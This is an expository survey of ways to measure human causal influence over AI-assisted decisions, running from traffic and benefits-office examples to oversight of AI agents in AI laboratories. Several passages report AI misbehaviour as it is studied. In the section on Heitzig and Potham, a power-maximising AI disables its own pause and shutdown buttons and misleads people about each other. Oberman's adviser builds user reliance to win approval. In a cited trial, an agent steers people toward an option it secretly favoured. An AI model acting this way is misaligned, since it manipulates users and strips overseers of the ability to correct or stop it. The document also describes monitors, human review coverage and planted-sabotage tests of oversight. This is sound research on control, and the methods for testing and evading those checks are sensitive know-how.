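Real cars and pedestrians move continuously rather than in cells, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) lets each agent choose an acceleration in any direction, up to a maximum strength, and hold it for a short time. A program divides the possible accelerations into small blocks, simulates the resulting paths and rules out every block that could lead to a collision. The total size of the remaining blocks replaces the number of safe moves.

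When a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian, who slows down for it, the robot scores 0.3 and the pedestrian −0.1. George and colleagues also calculate how much freedom each agent keeps, compared with a case in which everybody else takes the reference action. The robot keeps all of its freedom and the pedestrian keeps 70%, which the researchers interpret as the pedestrian's remaining causal responsibility for their own path.

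In some of the twelve case studies, slowing down is more aggressive than speeding up, contrary to the common assumption. Where two paths cross, an agent that slows down can score 0.1 because it stays in the other's way for longer. If it speeds up, it gets out of the way and scores −0.2. Agents that accelerate past each other also get positive scores, even when their paths never cross. Traffic engineers' usual measure, the time to a collision, is undefined in those cases.

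The measure fails when two agents block the same options. In one case study, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them, leaving it no safe option. Both still score 0, because if either had kept still, the other would have hit the third agent anyway. The but-for test fails in the same way for an 11–0 vote.

### Scores for groups

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, use the term *causal responsibility gap* for cases where a group has reduced somebody's options but no individual in it gets a positive score. They fill the gap by scoring the group as a whole, switching all its members to their reference actions at once. Suppose a pedestrian would have five safe moves, but two robots each block the same two. Removing one robot still leaves only three moves, so each robot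 scores 0. Removing both restores all five, so together they score (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4.

Applying this to everybody present would blame bystanders too. The researchers therefore search for the smallest groups that make a difference and rank them in tiers. The first tier contains agents that restrict somebody, either on their own or only jointly with others. The next contains agents whose influence appears only once those in the first tier have switched to their reference actions. Their main example is a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians. The robot restricts three of them according to individual scores, but all seven according to the group analysis.

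In simulations with eight agents, group effects were strongest when all of them crossed an intersection aggressively, and weakened as the agents moved further apart. The simulated agents followed fixed policies and didn't react to one another, so group effects may occur at different rates on real streets. The tiers rank agents but don't determine how to divide a penalty among them, so the researchers suggest adding the Shapley value.

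### Empowerment

FeAR counts moves that avoid a collision, but people usually want more from their options than that. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. It is the capacity of the channel from actions to later states, as if the agent were using its actions to send a message to its own future:

E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)],

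where A is the action, S the later state, and H the entropy used in the ResQu model. The bracket gives the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions.

A person with four buttons that reliably do four different things has an empowerment of 2 bits. If two of the buttons do the same thing, it falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the result is random whichever button the person presses, empowerment is 0. Someone who always presses the same one of four distinct buttons still has 2 bits, because empowerment depends on which buttons they could press, unlike the responsibility share, which depends on the ones people actually press.

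### An AI that maximises human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose to make something similar the objective of an AI system. The AI wouldn't try to learn what people want, which is uncertain and changes. It would try to keep them able to achieve many different things. For one person, Heitzig and Potham define power as

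W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)^ζ.

- g is a possible goal, such as reaching a certain place, and the sum runs over all the goals on a list.
- V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it, given how the AI expects everyone to behave. It counts for less if the goal takes longer.
- ζ is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can achieve for certain give X = 2, while four goals with a probability of ½ each give only 4 × ¼ = 1.
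- The logarithm turns X, the effective number of goals, into bits.

V(g) allows for habits and mistakes, so more choice isn't always better. If people pick the wrong item more often as a menu grows, the menu has a best length. For example, when ζ = 2 and a person picks the intended item from a menu of six about 60% of the time, the best length is six. An AI that maximised empowerment would instead add as many items as it could.

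The AI's reward at any moment combines everybody's X:

U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η,

where the sum now runs over people. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, if one person has one option and another has four, the sum is 1 + ¼ = 1.25. If both have two, it is ½ + ½ = 1, which is better because of the minus sign, although the total is 2 bits in both cases. The AI also can't justify reducing one person from two options to one by giving more to somebody who already has at least two. The other parameter, η, is slightly above 1 and discourages the AI from sacrificing power now for power later.

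The AI maximises the expected sum of these rewards over time, giving later ones less weight. It does this "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always, in case the formula leaves out something important about power.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. The human's goal was to reach a particular square, but the robot wasn't given this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a specified task, but the case is easy because opening a door that blocks most of the map would increase nearly any measure of options.

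### Side effects the authors admit

Heitzig and Potham also worked through several situations on paper, and some of the results are less reassuring. An AI that does research for people may make discoveries that only it can use. Its power could then grow faster than people's power, even though it is trying only to increase theirs.

The AI might also mislead people about each other. In one example, two people can each cooperate or defect, and each does best by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other. If their expectations are correct, one cooperates and succeeds with probability 1/3, while the other defects and is certain to succeed. If the AI convinces both that the other will defect, both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4, an outcome the objective favours even though it depends on deception. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people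 believe about each other and how they actually behave.

The AI may also interfere with its own off switch. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considers itself very empowering, it might disable the pause button too. In the paper's numerical example, a person has the equivalent of 100 options with the AI's help, and the AI disables both buttons only if the person would have about one option or fewer without it. The people who depend most on the AI therefore can't pause it. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition forbids an AI to ignore a shutdown request, however useful the AI is, but it doesn't prevent this problem because an AI that disables the button never receives a request.

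Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases total human power by their measure. This reasoning assumes the measure is right. They call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

### An adviser whose influence grows

An AI can reduce a person's power without locking any doors. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers one that can only give advice. His example is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. The share of behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes from one round to the next:

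new ε = (1 − d) × ε + b × (1 − ε),

where d is the rate at which reliance fades and b is how strongly the adviser's latest message builds it.

Oberman's *disempowerment index* is the value the person could have secured alone at the start, minus the value they can expect to secure now. Both use the person's original goals. The index has three parts:

index = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit.

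Displacement is the harm that past advice has already done to the person's position. The lost guarantee is the further value the person could no longer be sure of if the adviser turned hostile. The credit accounts for the actual adviser being better than a hostile one.

Suppose a person can do a valuable task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the valuable one without advice. If they follow advice 30% of the time, a hostile adviser can reduce their average to 0.7, so the lost guarantee is 0.3. If the adviser recommends the valuable task, the credit is also 0.3 and the index is 0.

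An AI adviser that earns approval from its user may gain by building reliance, because people who rely on it rate its answers more highly. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains from sending the first such message add up to 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds they add up to 0.102, so one extra round changes the best strategy even though the AI and its reward are the same.

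A test of the adviser's influence on the day it is released would miss this. Oberman proves that an enforced limit on reliance caps how much of the guarantee is lost, and that wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes the incentive to build that influence, but neither measure undoes displacement. The model leaves out skills that fade with disuse, changes in what people want, and people who use advice to form a plan of their own. Oberman describes the protection as "per-relationship, not systemic", since the people who enforce a limit may themselves rely on AI.

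### Options on a list and options in use

All these measures depend on which options the modeller lists. When a robot reduces a pedestrian's moves from five to four, its score is 0.2. If the modeller splits each of the four remaining moves into a slow and a fast version, the count falls from nine to eight and the score drops to 0.11, although the robot does the same thing. FeAR also gives every move the same weight, so losing the only way off a motorway counts no more than losing one of several speeds.

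The continuous version has the same problem. It measures accelerations by strength and direction, which gives gentle ones as much weight as violent ones. The gentle ones would take up less area on an ordinary map of forward and sideways acceleration. The robot in the U-turn example mostly blocks gentle accelerations, so its value of 0.3 would probably be lower on such a map.

Heitzig and Potham's list of goals has the same weakness, and they consider giving plausible goals more weight. Somebody would then have to decide which goals are plausible, which brings back some of the guesswork about people's wishes that Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid. Oberman needs no list of goals, but he needs to know how much the person originally valued each result. He sets empowerment aside partly because a number of bits doesn't show how much worse off somebody has become.

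In the benefits office example, the result depends heavily on whether a measure accounts for people's habits. Suppose all 1,000 decisions last month were correct, and each caseworker would also have decided them correctly alone.

| Measure | Independent caseworker | Compliant caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| FeAR score of the system's recommendation | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment through the signature, per claim | 1 bit | 1 bit |
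| Heitzig and Potham's power, per claim | 1 bit | Almost 0 bits |
| Lost guarantee | 0 | 98% |
| Disempowerment index | 0 | 0 |

The first two measures give both caseworkers the same score, because each can approve or refuse any claim, whatever the system recommends. The third gives them different scores because it includes habits. Even if the compliant caseworker wanted the opposite of what the system recommended, he would still follow the recommendation 98% of the time. An AI that maximised his power would therefore have a reason to withhold its recommendations from him.

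The lost guarantee also differs between them, since a hostile system could make 980 of his decisions wrong and none of hers. But the full index is 0 for both, because the credit for the system's good advice cancels the loss. An office that reported only the index would not learn of his reliance until the advice had gone bad.

The office would have to run the reversal test before using either measure that distinguishes between the caseworkers, and that test already shows the difference without a list of goals.

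## An AI laboratory: measuring how much of its work people still direct

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. Programs called *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves, write much of the code and run many of the experiments. How closely people direct them varies. The figures that companies have begun to publish mostly describe labour or review, neither of which is the same as human causal influence. The *labour share* is the part of the work that people do themselves, and *review coverage* is the part of the agents' activity that somebody examines.

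### Six levels of automation

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released a set of such figures in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development (R&D) AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. To measure the first of these, Anthropic created a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI with six automation levels:

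- **AL0:** AI isn't involved.
- **AL1 and AL2:** AI helps, but does less than at AL3.
- **AL3 ("collaborates"):** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. People still make the decisions and fit the parts together.
- **AL4 ("leads"):** AI does most of a task from a high-level request. People supervise, correct its course and approve the output.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, with no person involved.

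Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from records of internal work, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above. Anthropic reports no measured area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

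The index is closer to a labour share than to a measure of influence. The definition of AL4 includes a supervisor, but a task counts as AL4 whether the supervisor sends back half of the AI's output or approves all of it unread. A rater who had only the benefits office's records would have to assign its two caseworkers the same level.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Human raters would avoid that risk, but they would be reading the same records, in which a message such as "looks good, go ahead" may follow an hour of checking or none. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks any leading developer could reproduce the index from its own data and have an outsider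 validate it. The outsider could confirm that the ratings match the records, but not how carefully people checked the work.

Counts of code more clearly measure shares of labour. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. Line counts also don't show who decided what the code should do.

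### Doing the work and deciding the result

One of Anthropic's own experiments shows how much people's share of the work can differ from their influence on the result. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress in closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

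People decided which question the agents answered but had very little influence over how they answered it. They chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role a person played. If people spent eight hours on their part, the agents did 99% of the work. But none of these results would exist if people had chosen another problem, and a different rubric could have favoured different methods.

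We can make the contrast sharper with two invented laboratories that each have to choose between designs A and B for their next model.

In the *automated laboratory*, agents spend 990 hours on experiments and write a report showing that A is safer and B is faster, without recommending either. The head of research spends 10 hours on the report and chooses between them according to whether she thinks safety or speed matters more. Nobody reads the agents' transcripts, the records of everything they did.

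In the *manual laboratory*, staff spend 990 hours writing code and running experiments. An AI system then spends 10 hours ranking the two designs. A security team reads its whole transcript, and the head of research signs whichever design ranks first.

| | Automated laboratory | Manual laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People's share of the hours | 1% | 99% |
| Share of AI activity that people review | 0% | 100% |
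| Does the choice change if the head's own view changes? | Always | Never |

People are firmly in charge of the choice of design in the automated laboratory, but have lost control of it in the manual one. Anyone who looked only at labour and review would conclude the opposite about who controls each laboratory.

The head of the automated laboratory still depends on the agents in other ways. If their report had mixed up the two safety results, she might have chosen the wrong design for her own purposes. Her view and the report can both be decisive, just as the compliant caseworker's signature and the recommendation he copied both had a degree of responsibility of 1. She also chooses only among the designs in the report, so if the agents tried a third design and left it out, her judgment had no effect on whether it was rejected.

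Models may soon make some of these choices too. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall. But a researcher who expects the model to choose better has a reason to follow it, and more of the 1% would then resemble the manual laboratory's signature.

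### How much of the agents' activity people review

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, has estimated review coverage from company disclosures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI R&D to agents, and tracks it separately for work, review and decision-making.

They think companies have handed off nearly all the work. By November 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Both figures measure how much of the labour AI does. Decision-making has been handed off the least, because people still set the overall direction, and senior staff and safety committees make the most consequential decisions.

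For review, Pistillo and colleagues reconstruct a figure that Anthropic doesn't publish:

1. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of the agents' transcripts a week.
2. They flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore lie between 100,000/0.002 = 50 million and 100,000/0.001 = 100 million.
3. People review about 50 transcripts a week, which is between 50/100,000,000 = 0.00005% and 50/50,000,000 = 0.0001%.

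The report's summary uses a more cautious "less than 0.01%", partly because OpenAI's disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions were sent for review. The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

These percentages cover only dedicated safety review. They exclude review by engineers who read the code an agent has just written for them, and by everyone who supervises a task at AL4. The summary's statement that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity is therefore too broad, although the estimate is sound for dedicated safety review.

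Low coverage needn't mean low influence, because the 50 transcripts people read each week aren't a random sample. Suppose 20 transcripts in a week contain serious problems and the monitors include all 20 in the 50. The reviewers would see every serious problem while reading one transcript in a million or fewer. But they could also read half of all transcripts and never stop anything. To measure their influence, we would need to compare what happened after they read the 50 with what would have happened if they hadn't.

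Anthropic also reports a coverage of 100%. Mint explains that an online monitor checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Because this monitor is automated, the agents have complete coverage by machines but almost none by dedicated human reviewers, and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

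Anthropic says that the rate at which its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task has fallen steadily for a year. Like a low override rate, this could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people check its work less closely. Anthropic also reports a success rate of 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model counts a task as a success if the agent clearly completed it without needing corrections, so mistakes that neither the user nor the model notices would inflate the rate.

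Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic finding, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. In Baum and Laux's terms, people are gates at those points, since the session doesn't continue until they reply. But the figure doesn't measure how much people direct the work, because the waiting time can include time when they are away, and typing "continue" ends a wait just as changing the plan does.

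Because even a careful review can come too late, Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring *time-to-review-and-patch*, the total time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours, so faster flagging would have made little difference. A surge of flags could also overwhelm reviewers. If they reviewed 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

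### Planting mistakes for people to find

The most useful proposals in the Apollo report test what reviewers do when something is wrong. For *end-to-end detection efficacy*, evaluators plant flaws across the agents' activity, such as a code change that creates a hidden way into the system. They measure the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security in the United States already tests screeners this way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose results the inspectors know but the laboratory doesn't.

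The combined score doesn't show how much people contribute. Suppose the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted flaws and people catch 5 of the remaining 10, so 5% get through. After an upgrade, the monitors catch 99 and people miss the last one. Safety clearly improves, because only 1% now get through, but the human contribution falls from five flaws to none. Pistillo and colleagues want to focus on the human reviewers, which would mean reporting their results separately. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

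A second test concerns decisions that a company refuses to delegate, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. Evaluators would plant flawed proposals among those the agents submit, and report

flawed proposals that people override / all planted flawed proposals.

This measure comes closer than any other in the report to measuring human causal influence. It is a one-directional version of the reversal test, and the compliant caseworker would score about 2% on it.

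A company should report this score together with how often people reject sound proposals, because the score alone doesn't show whether they can tell sound proposals from flawed ones. A manager who rejects 90% of all proposals, whatever their quality, would override about 90% of the flawed ones. A manager who can tell them apart could get the same score while rejecting only 5% of the sound ones.

A low score is also ambiguous. Pistillo and colleagues say it could signal rubber-stamping, but the manager may have read the proposal carefully and missed a subtle flaw. Evaluators could distinguish the two by giving the same evidence to other managers without the AI's recommendation. If 60% of them spot the flaw but only 30% of those who see the recommendation do, the recommendation has halved the detection rate. If 30% of both groups spot it, the flaw is hard to find. The choice of flaws matters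 too, because a company that planted only obvious ones could get an excellent score even if its staff were inattentive.

A harder problem is that companies rarely decide on large training runs, so there are few chances to test people's review of them. If evaluators plant five flawed proposals in a year and people catch four, the score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%. People may also read more carefully when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate how well people review ordinary work.

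Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by researchers at Anthropic that gives some reason to expect low scores. People working with an AI agent chose the option it secretly favoured 86% of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway.

### Who sets the direction

Planted proposals can test only decisions that reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions they reserve for people and describe any case in which an agent made one. Such a list records authority, since it shows which decisions are meant to need a person's approval. Anthropic has said that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

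For the choice of research questions and experiments, Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting automation levels for each type of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task. A single percentage can hide such a line. In a company with four equally large research programmes, AI leads 25% of the work whether it leads a quarter of the tasks in each programme or all the tasks in one programme and none in the other three. In the second case, nobody closely directs any stage of the programme that AI leads. California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require reporting similar to Anthropic's, which gives only totals.

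The other proposed measure is how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments without asking anyone. Like empowerment, it describes what they could do, whether or not they do it. An agent that leads a narrow project to make code run faster is at AL4, but it can do less to shape the next model than an agent at the same level with a large computing budget for training experiments.

### The gap between needed and actual oversight

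Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, start from the amount of oversight a company needs. They define oversight of AI R&D as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the results they want. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. If agents triple the number of code changes while reviewers check the same number as before, the gap widens even if the reviewers are just as careful.

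Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, which are easier to audit than a human colleague's thoughts, and researchers who no longer write code could use that time for checking. Chan and colleagues point out that these researchers might instead use it to make models more capable. They distinguish the oversight achieved from *oversight capacity* (the expertise, labour and tools available for oversight), because a company may choose not to use the capacity it has.

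Needed and achieved oversight have no common unit, so a company can't calculate the gap by subtraction. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that together indicate how it is changing. Those that bear most directly on the human role are:

| Metric | What the company records | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of oversight | Share of deliberate sabotage by a test AI that the company's systems detect | Detection by people and machines together |
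| AI in high-stakes decisions | Survey answers about AI's part in choices such as deployment | People's impressions of AI's influence |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including oversight | Labour |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI outputs with defects, at each level of oversight | Possibly causal influence |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | Labour available |
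| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | Labour share, in money |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | Authority |

The retrospectives include the word "possibly" because companies don't choose at random which outputs to check. Suppose a company finds defects in 4% of the code that people reviewed thoroughly and in 2% of the code they only skimmed. The difference probably arose because the company reserved thorough review for the most difficult code. If the company instead assigned the level of review at random and found defects in 2% of the thoroughly reviewed code and 5% of the skimmed code, it could conclude that thorough review prevented defects in about 3% of outputs. That would measure a causal effect on defects only, so it would miss other effects of review, such as a reviewer persuading the team to drop a whole project.

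Another of the 14 metrics comes from experiments that compare people, AI systems and teams of both on the same research tasks. If the person in a team only oversees the AI, and the team does better than the AI alone, the oversight improves the results. Chan and colleagues caution that if the person and the AI mostly work side by side, the comparison doesn't measure oversight. The comparison can also miss influence that doesn't improve the results, like that of the weak students in Douer and Meyer's factory experiment.

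Chan and colleagues expect the retrospectives to take more effort than the other oversight metrics, and suggest that companies begin with the survey, time records and permission lists. If companies follow that advice, their first reports will mostly cover labour and authority, with very little on whether human judgment changes the results.

### Outsiders with access

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that evidence on automated AI R&D came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. In the autumn, the independent evaluator METR collected its own evidence at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR had internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about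 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

This estimate measures AI's causal influence on the pace of research, not how much influence people have lost. METR attributed the speed-up mainly to AI that helps researchers, and found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If the work needs both AI and researchers, removing either would slow it down.

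Readers can't fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Pistillo and colleagues add that the assessment did not include a planned check of how much computing power goes to safety. Anthropic itself reports that safety received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D during one week in July.

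Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams' access. That would let them verify the labour shares and the review coverage. To measure human influence, they would also need permission to plant proposals or vary what staff see before deciding.

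## From single decisions to an institution: whether the measures add up

Human influence on single decisions may not add up to human influence on an institution as a whole. Even if a laboratory or a benefits office knew exactly how much its staff influenced each decision, the average of those scores might misstate the human share of everything it does, as a small change to the benefits office shows.

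### A thousand claims and one threshold

So far the system has recommended refusing 200 claims every month. Suppose its threshold now varies, so that it recommends refusing 200 of the 1,000 claims in half the months and 100 in the rest. The compliant caseworker departs from it at the usual rates. He approves 5% of the claims it recommends refusing and refuses 1.25% of the others, and each departure is independent of the rest. The expected number of refusals is

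strict month: 200 × 0.95 + 800 × 0.0125 = 200
lenient month: 100 × 0.95 + 900 × 0.0125 = 106.

To see who accounts for the variation in these results, we can use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a single claim in a randomly chosen month, the probability of refusal is 15.3%, so the variance is 0.153 × 0.847 = 0.130. If we know the recommendation, the variance that remains is

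0.15 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.0125 × 0.9875 = 0.0176,

which is about 14% of the total. This is the caseworker's part.

For the monthly total, the independent departures on 1,000 claims contribute a variance of 1,000 × 0.0176 = 17.6. The threshold pushes the expected total 46.9 claims above or below its average, which adds 46.9², or about 2,197, to the variance. The caseworker now accounts for 17.6 of the total variance of about 2,215.

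| Source of variation | Single claim | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's departures | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Which claims the system picks out | 84.7% | 0% |
| The month's threshold | 1.7% | 99.2% |

The caseworker's share falls sharply because his departures largely cancel out, while the threshold pushes every claim in the same direction. With ten times as many claims, the variance due to his departures would be ten times as large and the variance due to the threshold a hundred times as large, so his share would fall to 0.08%.

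Both columns are correct. In a strict month the caseworker still approves about ten claims that the system recommended refusing, and those claimants get money because of him. But you couldn't tell from any average of his influence on single claims how little he affects the number of refusals.

He would affect it more if his departures followed a policy. Suppose that in half the months he approved none of the claims the system recommended refusing, and in the other half he approved 10% of them, whatever the threshold. His average rates would be the same, but his share of the monthly variance would rise to about 3.5%.

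Changing the threshold changes the decisions on these 94 claims only because this caseworker follows the recommendations. If the independent caseworker's refusals rose and fell in the same way, that would be because the claims differed from month to month, and changing the threshold would have no effect. The monthly totals are no better than the individual records for telling the two offices apart.

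In the compliant caseworker's office, the human share of the monthly total depends almost entirely on who sets the threshold. If a manager sets it, people account for all of the variation in the table's last column. If a program lowers it whenever the budget allows, they account for less than 1%. An engineer at the software vendor who has never seen a claim might also set the threshold. That would count as human influence, but it is probably not what an office means when it promises its claimants human decisions.

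*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that screen job applications, separates the job of interpreting a candidate's evidence from the authority to change the screening rules or grant exceptions. An office needs to measure influence at both points, because studying only the caseworker would miss the person who changes 94 claims at a time.

### Cases that nobody sees

A measure of the caseworker's influence also covers only the files that reach him. Suppose the office lets the system refuse 100 of the 200 claims automatically and sends him the remaining 900. If he treats the recommendations as before, he overrides 15 of the 900, so his override rate falls only from 2% to 1.7%. He still signs every decision he is shown, but he can no longer approve any of the 100 claims that the system refuses automatically.

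Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, describe the same problem in hiring. They interviewed staff at a municipality considering a commercial recruitment tool, and representatives of the tool's vendor. The tool filters out applicants who lack mandatory qualifications, interviews the rest by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Under the municipality's existing process, a recruiter and the hiring manager each scored the applications, then met to draw up a shortlist.

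The researchers modelled three ways of adding the tool. For each, they asked whether the people involved could still get the answers their jobs required. The hiring manager, for example, needed to know whether she could take responsibility for a decision, given how it was reached.

| Use of the tool | Who makes the shortlist | Can the manager tell whether she can take responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
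| Filters on mandatory qualifications only | Recruiter and manager, from their own scores | Yes |
| Ranking replaces their scores | Recruiter and manager, from the ranking | Partly |
| Ranking has a cut-off | The tool | Not for applicants below the cut-off |

In the middle row, people still hold a meeting, but they arrive without opinions of their own. They can accept the ranking without effort, but to depart from it they have to go through each applicant's detailed scores. In the last row, the tool rejects everyone below the cut-off "unseen by any human assessor". The manager does choose among the remaining applicants, and a measure based on her choice alone could give her the highest possible score, but she can't reconsider anyone the tool has removed.

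Better records don't guarantee more human influence. The original process was informal, and its records didn't show the personnel manager how a decision was made. According to Brännström and colleagues, using the tool's ranking would make it partly possible to explain a decision, but would also reduce people's part in making it.

Filters can also conceal human influence. The tool sends a minority of applicants to human evaluators at the company that runs it, but the scores don't show which applicants those were. At Barcelona's public employment agency, a single analyst turns each vacancy into search terms and decides whom to shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the agency, found no formal protocol for this step and no record of why the analyst included or excluded anyone. The employer makes the final choice, but only from the applicants the analyst shortlisted.

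### One model in many offices

Measuring each institution separately can also miss the combined effect of their decisions. Suppose a well-qualified applicant applies to five employers, each of which follows the verdict of an AI model that wrongly rejects 20% of such people. If the employers use different models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same model and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance is 1 in 5. An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate and the same human influence in both cases.

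Using models from different companies may not solve this. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), nine models evaluated applications from 500 candidates, with cover letters written by various AI models, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. The evaluators showed a consistent order of preference among the writing models, whatever the candidate's quality, and some bias towards their own writing. If different employers' models share a preference, their mistakes will overlap. The experiment didn't measure how many recruiters would have followed the scores.

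In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) extend the concern to the advice people seek about health, money or the law. They draw on research into *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Even if the algorithm makes each decision-maker more accurate, society can end up worse off because it loses the variety that helps people notice and correct errors. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that personalised systems, varied questions and distrust of AI could all weaken the effect. They also concede that nobody yet knows how widely people let AI decide for them, because most studies ask about intentions or use and don't observe decisions.

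### Where the rules come from

The manager who sets the benefits office's threshold may have asked an AI system where to put it. If he accepts its suggestion without much thought, he is in the same position as the compliant caseworker, except that his decision affects 94 claims. An analyst who intervened on his decision would still find that he determines nearly all the variation in the monthly total. To find out where the threshold came from, the analyst would have to change the advice the manager received.

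Chin and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which lower-level goals serve higher ones, and point out that losing control at a lower level doesn't have to mean losing it at a higher one. By that standard, an office could hand over every individual claim and remain in control as long as it still chose the policy. But they also require that whoever is in control can change their goals later. If an office let an AI system choose its threshold, and then judged the results by targets the same system had proposed, it might never find a reason to change the threshold or the targets.

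It may become impossible to say what people would have wanted without the advice. Companies train models on what people write and do, and people who use those models then produce the data for later ones. A developer can filter out machine-written text but, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out, can't recover the behaviour of people whom no model has influenced. The same difficulty would affect a trial at the benefits office. Withholding recommendations for a month would show how the caseworker decides without them now, after years of seeing them.

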